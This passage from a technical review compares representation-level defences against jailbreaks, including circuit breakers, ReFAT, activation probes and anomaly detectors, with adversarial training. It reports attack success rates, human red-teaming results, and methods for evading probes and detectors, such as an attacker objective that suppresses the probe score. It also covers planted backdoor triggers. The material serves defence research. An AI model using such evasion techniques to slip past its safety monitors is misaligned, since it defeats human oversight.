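Here q is the probability of removing the feature in a given training pass. A second term trains the model on helpful replies to harmless requests, without removing the feature. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless ones that look risky. To reduce computation, they left out the m·v̂ term during training.

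The refusal direction soon goes out of date as training shifts the model's activations, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Yu and colleagues count an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training. After training, the model runs normally and nothing is removed from its activations.

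With the full formula, ablation at a layer makes the average activations for harmful requests equal to those for harmless ones. To keep refusing, the model must then use features that distinguish particular kinds of harmful request. ReFAT relies on the assumption that a model trained this way will also refuse under real attacks.

The direction depends on the requests used to compute it. Some GCG prompts still worked on a ReFAT model, often by getting it to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions used to compute the direction were too different from such language, and they recommend a more varied set.

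### Representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues dispensed with attacks during training altogether. Representation rerouting, the main algorithm in their work on circuit breaking, pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values and holds the others still. It uses two collections of text:

- The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and replies, which the researchers generated with a language model that had no safeguards. For models that already refuse, some examples leave out the request, which could otherwise trigger a refusal instead of the activations the researchers wanted to change. On Llama-3-8B, adding such examples lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.
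- The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful. For Llama-3, it also contains refusals. Leaving these out reduced attack success further, to 0.6%, but lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.0 to 7.7.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference. The other gets adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to its existing weights. Let a be an activation list from the frozen copy and a′ the corresponding list from the copy in training. Each step goes like this:

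1. Run both copies on a batch from each collection.
2. On the harmful text, compute the rerouting loss, max(0, cos(a, a′)), where cos(a, a′) = a·a′ / (‖a‖‖a′‖).
3. On the retained text, compute the retain loss, ‖a − a′‖₂.
4. Update the adapters to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The weights change during training. At step t of T, they are:

- α(1 − t/2T) for the rerouting loss
- α · t/2T for the retain loss

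For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps. The weight on the rerouting loss therefore starts at about 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rises from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain loss can start with little weight because the two copies are identical at first, but it matters more as rerouting begins to disturb activations that should stay the same. Training took 20 minutes on one processor.

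#### The cosine loss in two dimensions

Suppose that a piece of harmful text gives the original model the activations (3, 4), which have length 5. Before training, the second copy has the same activations:

cos = (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 1, so the loss is 1.

If training moves them to (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25, and the loss falls to 0.6. At (4, −3), the two lists are perpendicular:

cos = (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the loss is 0.

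Moving further, to (−3, −4), would give a cosine of −1, but the maximum with zero keeps the loss at 0, so training doesn't push the activations towards the exact opposite of the original ones. Length doesn't affect this loss either, since (30, 40) still has a cosine of 1 with (3, 4). If harmless text originally gives (2, 1) and now gives (2, 1.5), the retain loss is 0.5.

Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations towards random vectors. One version of this method needed careful tuning and did not converge on Llama-3, so they preferred the cosine loss.

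#### What rerouting does to the reply

The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In practice, a rerouted model often begins a harmful reply and then lapses into meaningless text. One likely reason is that the adapters cover only layers 0 to 20, and the loss applies at layers 10 and 20. The later layers are unchanged but receive activations unlike any they were trained on.

To check when rerouting takes effect, the researchers started the model's reply with the opening words of instructions for making a drug. From layer 10 onwards, the activations differed sharply from the original model's while the model was still reading those words. When the researchers put hyphens inside the drug's name, a rerouted Mistral-7B diverged from the original only after it had begun to write.

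The method assumes that perpendicular activations are useless for producing harmful text. The loss can't guarantee this, because it compares each activation list only with its own original. In the two-dimensional example, (4, −3) might be what the original model computes for some other harmful sentence. Such a coincidence is much less likely with thousands of activations instead of two.

Representation rerouting also works only when some outputs are harmful regardless of the input. Zou and colleagues point out that it can't protect an ordinary image classifier, because no label is harmful in itself.

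### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum at each token t and converts it into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(w·a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer trains only w and b, so the probe can't damage the model's abilities. If the probability passes a threshold, the system can stop the reply and show a refusal instead, so false alarms can block harmless replies.

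A probe needs very little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculated that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

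#### Learning from labels for whole conversations

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had labels for whole exchanges, but their probe has to classify a reply as the model writes it. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and training the probe on the exchange's label at every token would lead it to flag those sentences too.

They made two changes. First, they averaged the probe's raw score, z, over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. Then they gave each position t a weight that depends on its averaged score:

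weight_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. Weighting the positions equally gives a loss of about 2.7, nearly all of it from the harmless opening. With the new weights, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight, and the loss falls to about 0.06. If the exchange were harmless, the score of 3 would be a false alarm, and the weighted loss would be about 3.0. The probe therefore learns to raise at least one confident alarm in a harmful exchange and none in a harmless one.

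When the probe is in use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This requires storing only one number between tokens.

#### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's earlier constitutional classifiers were separate language models that checked prompts and replies against written rules about forbidden content. In the 2026 system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every exchange as the model generates it. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text. The final score combines the two:

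z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe only refers exchanges to the second stage, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The probe saves computation and also contributes to the final decision. Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, and on stored jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other.

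An intermediate design retrains part of the model as the detector. In an earlier study, Anthropic fine-tuned a copy of the model's final layer. This detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, but it needs more compute than a linear probe.

#### Long prompts and long tasks

A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage. If 50 tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.97, so the prompt looks harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried taking the highest score instead of the average. Another version averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages, which also reduces the effect of a single odd token.

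Their probes check user prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their two-stage design passes prompts with very low scores, treats those with very high scores as harmful, and leaves the rest for a language model to decide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

An AI agent's task can run through many messages and actions, some harmful and some not. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, gave their probe a memory for such cases. The probe, built at the company Reflection AI, has about 350,000 trainable parameters and uses a simple recurrent network called a minGRU. At each token, it updates a list of numbers, s:

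s_t = (1 − u_t) · s_(t−1) + u_t · n_t

The probe computes the new content n_t and the update rate u_t from the current activations. When u_t is 0.1, the probe keeps 90% of the old memory. The model's activations already reflect earlier text, but the memory lets the probe learn what to carry forward.

Alfano and colleagues also labelled short chunks of each conversation instead of the whole conversation. When a model refuses a harmful request, the request counts as harmful and the refusal as safe. The probe can then learn to raise its score at the request and lower it at the refusal. A language model assigned the labels by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and left a chunk unlabelled when different plausible answers led to different verdicts. The probe may still learn the labelling model's consistent mistakes.

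#### What a probe assumes

A probe works only if harmful content leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations, and if an attacker can't remove the pattern without losing the harmful reply. An attacker who knows about the probe can search for both at once by minimising:

−log p(h | x′) + λ · probe score

Here λ sets how much effort the attacker puts into evading the probe. Zou and colleagues tested their probes only against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. A probe is also specific to one model, because the same pattern of activations can mean something else in another. Developers therefore generally have to retrain the probe when they update the model.

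### Detecting unusual activations and skipping layers

Most probes need examples of harmful text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents one of a family of detectors that developers fit to harmless prompts alone. Such a detector learns what normal activations look like and flags large departures from them. In the simplest case, if a measurement averages 10 on harmless prompts with a standard deviation of 2, a prompt that gives 20 is suspicious. The developer doesn't have to collect jailbreaks, but has to assume that jailbreaks produce abnormal activations and that unusual harmless prompts don't.

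*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) instead proposes identifying the layers that most strongly encode the difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, then skipping some of them when the model runs. This requires no retraining and saves some computing. The researchers tested the method on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its usual refusals, so that existing safeguards wouldn't hide the effect. The experiment doesn't show how much layer skipping would add to a model that already refuses harmful requests.

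## Do representation-level defences generalise further than adversarial training?

Representation-level defences often generalise further than adversarial training against standard attacks, but much less reliably against attackers who adapt to them. Latent adversarial training made an image classifier more resistant to unfamiliar attacks than ordinary adversarial training did, though it barely helped a text classifier. In its developers' tests, representation rerouting let through about a third as many attacks as adversarial training. Other researchers later got rerouted models to comply with between half and all of the harmful requests they tried. A 2026 comparison on newer models is more favourable to training on activations, but the team that trained the defended models also designed the adaptive attacks on them.

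### Latent training against attacks it never saw

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 for one epoch, one with PGD perturbations to the pixels, one with PGD perturbations to a late layer's activations, and one with random perturbations to those activations. They tested them on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection, leaving out FGSM and PGD because these resembled the training attack.

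Training with several perturbation limits and saving many versions of each network gave each method a trade-off curve, which shows the best robust accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. The curve for latent training was the highest throughout. Latent training also increased the area under the curve by 68% more than pixel training did. If pixel training added 1 unit of area, latent training added 1.68, and both gains could be small in percentage points of accuracy.

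Most versions of the pixel-trained network were less robust to the 18 attacks than the original network. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that pixel-level adversarial training helped against unforeseen attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict between the results, because some of their pixel-trained versions also improved. However, the adversarial training lasted only one epoch, so the experiment may understate what a full course would achieve.

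Latent training's advantage over adversarial training nearly disappeared for text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on story excerpts that Ziegler and colleagues had labelled for injuries, then tested it on human-written attacks. Latent training improved the trade-off only 1.1% more than adversarial training did. The difference may be small because the two methods were much more alike here than in the image experiment. Adversarial training perturbed token embeddings and latent training perturbed activations at layer 3 of 24, so both changed continuous values near the start of the network.

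#### Hidden triggers

Before this training, the researchers had also planted eight hidden triggers in each model, none of which appeared in the later training data. In the image classifier, latent training removed triggers better than pixel training did, by 68% for triggers made of a pasted patch and by 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of a photograph.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed the triggers better than embedding training did when one set of conversations was used and worse when another was used, although the triggers were the same. Some runs made the triggers more effective. This happened with latent training, embedding training and random changes to the activations, so it doesn't require a search for harmful changes. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether a run weakened or strengthened it.

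### Rerouting against adversarial training

Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with R2D2, which trains against GCG, on models from the Mistral-7B family. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | R2D2 | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
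| Written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilled answers | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Changes to embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Changes to deeper activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than rerouting against GCG, the attack it trained on, and against requests in other languages, but rerouting did better in every other test. The differences were largest for transferred TAP attacks and for prefilled answers, where the model has to continue a reply that has already begun. This fits the claim that adversarial training protects best against the attack used in training.

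But the two models differed in more than the defence. The R2D2 model started with only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example replies, while Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to a different model, Mistral's finished chat assistant. Even without an attack, the R2D2 model answered 16.5% of harmful requests, more than three times as many as the rerouted model, so the attacks don't account for the whole gap. R2D2 was also an early form of adversarial training. A fairer test would apply rerouting and a newer form to the same model.

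The attacks were not entirely new to the rerouted models either. The training data contained no attack prompts, but the researchers chose the training settings by testing on stored attacks from HarmBench's validation set.

#### Generalising across kinds of harm

Rerouting is trained on harmful outputs, so it has to generalise to harmful outputs that its training set lacks. Zou and colleagues tested this by dividing the training data into six categories of harm and training a separate model on each. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on. Protection extended further to similar categories, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities helped more with the others than training on cybercrime did. The developer therefore has to anticipate kinds of harmful content, rather than kinds of prompt as in adversarial training.

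#### Images, agents and probes

Zou and colleagues also rerouted LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They attacked its images with 1,000 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Rerouting reduced compliance with harmful requests by 84%, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability stayed within 0.5% of the original. Avoiding harmful output is easier than classifying attacked images correctly, because even meaningless text counts as a success. For AI agents that call software functions, rerouting reduced harmful actions by more than 80%.

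Activation probes did nearly as well as rerouting when trained on the same data. Each probe's threshold was set so that it refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did. Averaged over five tests on Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 80.6% without a defence, 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe, and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 32.6%, 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%. None of the attackers was trying to evade the probes, so these results probably overstate the probes' robustness.

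### What other researchers found

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack with a few changes and without tuning it. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% on the rerouted Mistral-7B and from 9.6% to 100% on the rerouted Llama-3-8B. The new attack also succeeded on 100% of requests for three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to rerouting.

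The original figures should perhaps have raised doubts, because the attack set no limit on the size of the changes to the embeddings. When an unlimited attack still fails, the search is usually weak, and Athalye and colleagues had listed such a failure as one of their warning signs for image classifiers.

Schwinn and Geisler call the embedding attack "unrealistically strong" as a test of a company's private model, because a user who can only type text can't run it. The attack matters more for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Schwinn and Geisler's result refutes the claim that rerouted models are robust to embedding attacks, but it doesn't show how well they resist text attacks.

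#### The same model with different defences

Hu and colleagues tested circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and CAT (the embedding method) on the same Llama-3-8B model with the same text attacks. This avoids the main problem with the Mistral comparison. The rates are for 100 harmful requests.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Many random variations | Plain request | Diffusion attack | Any attack |
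|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |

The representation-level defences had no clear advantage here. Circuit breakers did slightly better than CAT against GCG and PAIR. But when the attacker could try many random variations, circuit breakers failed on more than half of the requests, while CAT never failed. Latent training was no better than CAT against any attack. The strongest attack succeeded almost every time against all three defences, and a difference of a few requests out of 100 is too small to rank them.

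The circuit-breaker model also answered 13% of the plain requests, compared with 1.2% in Zou and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues sampled several replies to each prompt, which probably explains some of the increase. A defence that stops a harmful reply most of the time is much weaker against somebody who can ask repeatedly.

As reported earlier, MixAT and DAT resisted the diffusion attack better, though only MixAT did so without training on prompts from the same generator.

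### Human testers

Most automated attacks send a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to hold whole conversations with defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Up to three testers could attempt each request, with up to 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

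Besides rerouting and latent adversarial training, the defences tested included Cygnet and DeRTa. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. DeRTa trains a model's outputs so that it can switch to a refusal partway through a reply.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
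| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Cygnet | not tested | 70.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for every text attack they tried, so the rise under human attack is particularly large. Rerouting looked weaker than Cygnet in the developers' automated tests but was stronger against people. Anyone who ranks defences by automated attacks may therefore pick the wrong one.

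The human and automated figures are not directly comparable, because the testers had several turns, while some of the automated attacks could use the model's parameters. If anything, the scoring was stricter for the testers, since at least one human reviewer and then GPT-4o, a language model, had to agree that a reply was harmful. The researchers describe their figures as a conservative lower bound. Successful attacks took about 14 minutes on average against rerouting and 17 against latent training.

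This study doesn't show that representation-level defences generalise less well than adversarial training. Li and colleagues deliberately left out defences trained against a particular attack, such as R2D2, and didn't report how often human attackers succeeded against the original Llama-3-8B. Both representation-level methods that they fully tested beat the output-level method against both human and automated attacks. The results do show that low success rates for automated attacks are weak evidence that a defence will withstand a patient human attacker.

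### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language-model defences, choosing an attack to suit each one and running it with ample compute. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Against circuit breakers on HarmBench, the success rate was 100%, using text prompts rather than the embedding attack of Schwinn and Geisler.

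Defences trained on outputs did no better. The same study broke StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, in every case it tested. Against Meta-SecAlign, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with a fixed set of injections and 96% of the time with the new attack. Four detectors that scan text for injections had failure rates from 71% to more than 90%. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they faced.

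Nasr and colleagues explain the failures of circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign by comparing these defences to image classifiers trained on fixed or weak perturbations. They argue that training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised during the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used. This explanation fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign better than circuit breakers, which train on harmful text rather than attacks. The 100% figure is still strong evidence against the hope that all attacks must pass through the representation that rerouting disrupts. Either some prompts get harmful replies without using that representation, or the training examples didn't capture enough of it.

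However, the 12 defences didn't include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training, which all update their attacks as the model changes, so the study doesn't show whether they would have resisted the new attack. It did include Data Sentinel, a detector trained against adaptive prompt injections, and the attack bypassed it every time, so such training doesn't guarantee robustness. SecPO, which trains on injections found by PAIR, offers some support for the argument, since it resisted its developers' adaptive attacks far better than Meta-SecAlign did.

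#### Evading detectors

Detectors that read activations have a similar problem. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can systematically bypass leading defences of this type by getting harmful replies while the activations look harmless. The attacks also defeated a detector that measured how unusual the full list of activations was, so *Revisiting JBShield* rejects the argument that an attacker would struggle to control thousands of activations at once.

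In everyday use, a probe can still catch attackers who don't know about it or can't see its score. But a low success rate for ordinary jailbreaks doesn't show that harmful content always leaves a trace that a probe can detect.

### A comparison with the same training data

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They used five open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Phi-4. For each model, they paired plain requests with attacked versions of them, then trained the model in two ways on the same pairs.

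Output-level training teaches the model to give the attacked prompt the answer that the original model gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training instead minimises this loss, summed over all layers and the last few tokens before the reply:

‖a(attacked prompt) − a₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here a is the list of activations in the model being trained, and a₀ is the corresponding list in the frozen original. If the original refuses a plainly worded harmful request, then after training a disguised version should produce nearly the same activations as the plain one and also be refused. This method moves the activations for attacked prompts towards values that already work, unlike rerouting, which moves harmful activations away from their old values.

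#### Jailbreaks

Training on about 100 pairs per model was enough for a large effect. On 100 harmful requests kept out of training, fixed attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against four of the five models after activation training. Output-level training also did well, with an attack success rate of 0% on two models.

The gap between activation training and output-level training widened when the attacker adapted to the defended model. This attacker succeeded nearly every time against the original models. Activation training cut the attacker's success rate to near zero on three models, while output-level training was much less reliable. The two methods were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B.

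#### Prompt injection

The results for prompt injection were more mixed. On one set of fixed injections, the attack success rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 4.4% with output-level training and 29.6% with activation training. The order reversed under adaptive attack, with rates of 57.4% for output-level training and 37.0% for activation training.

Activation training also did better under adaptive attack on three other models, but on one of these, a Gemma 4 model, neither method offered much protection. Output-level training was more robust on Phi-4, but it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks.

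These results are stronger evidence for representation-level training than the Mistral comparison is, because both methods used the same models and data. But they don't settle the comparison with adversarial training. Neither method generated new attacks as the model changed, which is the main strength of PGD-style training, so the experiment only compares training on outputs with training on activations. An earlier study of models without written reasoning found output-level training slightly more effective. Shah and colleagues also designed the adaptive attacks themselves, and the history of circuit breakers is a good reason to wait for other teams' attacks.

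### Tests on current commercial models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Two families of automated attack succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. A panel of five language models checked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree for it to count.

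These rates are far below those for the small open models, but the test can't show which safeguard is responsible. The models differ from Llama-3-8B in size, in ordinary safety training and probably in many other ways. Measuring the effect of a representation-level defence would require testing the same model with and without it. The test does show that a newer version of a model isn't always more robust, so developers have to repeat such tests after each release.

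### Refusals and lost ability

Zou and colleagues presented rerouting as a way to gain robustness with almost no loss of capability. On a conversation test, the rerouted Mistral-7B scored 7.53 out of 10, compared with 7.60 before rerouting and 6.00 for the adversarially trained R2D2 model. R2D2's earlier training was also different, so adversarial training may not explain all of its lower score.

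Over-refusal is harder to judge because the training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, the usual test for it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B answered 67.2% of XSTest requests, compared with 66.0% for the original model. They point out that this probably reflects training on the test and doesn't allow a fair comparison.

Rerouting also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured this on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The share refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B, nearly triple but still low, and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B.

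Latent adversarial training had a much larger effect. The Llama-3-8B model trained this way answered only 44.4% of XSTest requests, about the same as the 46.4% for CAT, so moving the attack deeper into the model didn't remove the tendency to refuse harmless requests. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.9%, while CAT left it almost unchanged at 63.7%. In the study by Shah and colleagues, activation training also lowered MMLU scores by a few points more than output-level training did.

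The human testers noticed similar problems. One said that the rerouted model could lapse into gibberish during an answer about what doctors do. Another, comparing several defended models, wrote, "I wouldn't want to use any of them". The testers' job was to provoke the safeguards, so their impressions don't measure how often an ordinary user would have trouble. But they show a drawback that may not show up in a benchmark score, since a single lapse into gibberish may make a conversation impossible to continue.

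### Adding activation methods to adversarial training on images

For image classifiers, researchers more often combine representation-level methods with adversarial training than use them in its place. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted a small module near the end of an adversarially trained network. The module uses a learned rule to scale down some groups of activations more than others. During training, the network also processes a version with those activations scaled up, and learns to make better predictions when they are scaled down.

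The module added less than 0.5% to the computation a ResNet-18 needs for one image. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. For the middle row, the researchers trained the network with the module but switched the module off for the test.

| Network | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
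| With the module, switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| With the module, switched on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

The total gain is 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. The middle row shows that training with the module improved accuracy by 2.4 points under both attacks. Switching it on added another 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module to avoid gradient masking, but this pattern suggests that some may remain. An attack tailored to the module would be a better test, especially since a tailored attack eliminated the apparent benefit of MeanSparse on a large network.

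The gains under AutoAttack were fairly consistent, ranging from about 1.4 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 across two network sizes and three forms of adversarial training. Two older modules that suppress suspect activations raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD but lowered it to 43.40% and 43.65% under AutoAttack.

These experiments used the same perturbation limit in training and in the main tests, so they show only better protection against familiar perturbations. Dai and colleagues' variation penalty is more relevant to generalisation because it helped against an attacker who could also use perturbations left out of training, though it greatly reduced clean accuracy.

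#### Robustness without training on attacks

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built an image classifier without adversarial training. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours, so a small disturbance to a few units should tend to die out. Before learning the labels, the network learned to predict one altered view of an image from another.

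On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, this network kept 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components. The oscillating design alone gave 64.98%, while the same pretraining on an ordinary ResNet gave almost no robustness. The network was less accurate on unaltered images than large adversarially trained networks. Increasing each oscillator from two dimensions to four improved accuracy on these images but greatly reduced robustness.

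The figure is slightly above the 74% or 75% of the best adversarially trained models, but the tests differ. The network starts from random internal states, which makes each gradient noisy, so the attack averaged gradients over 20 runs. Twenty runs may be enough, and Habibi and colleagues also ran gradient-free and transferred attacks to look for gradient masking. But Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 samples per image to break the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which had also appeared robust. An independent adaptive attack would show whether the oscillating network resists perturbations or only makes them harder to find.
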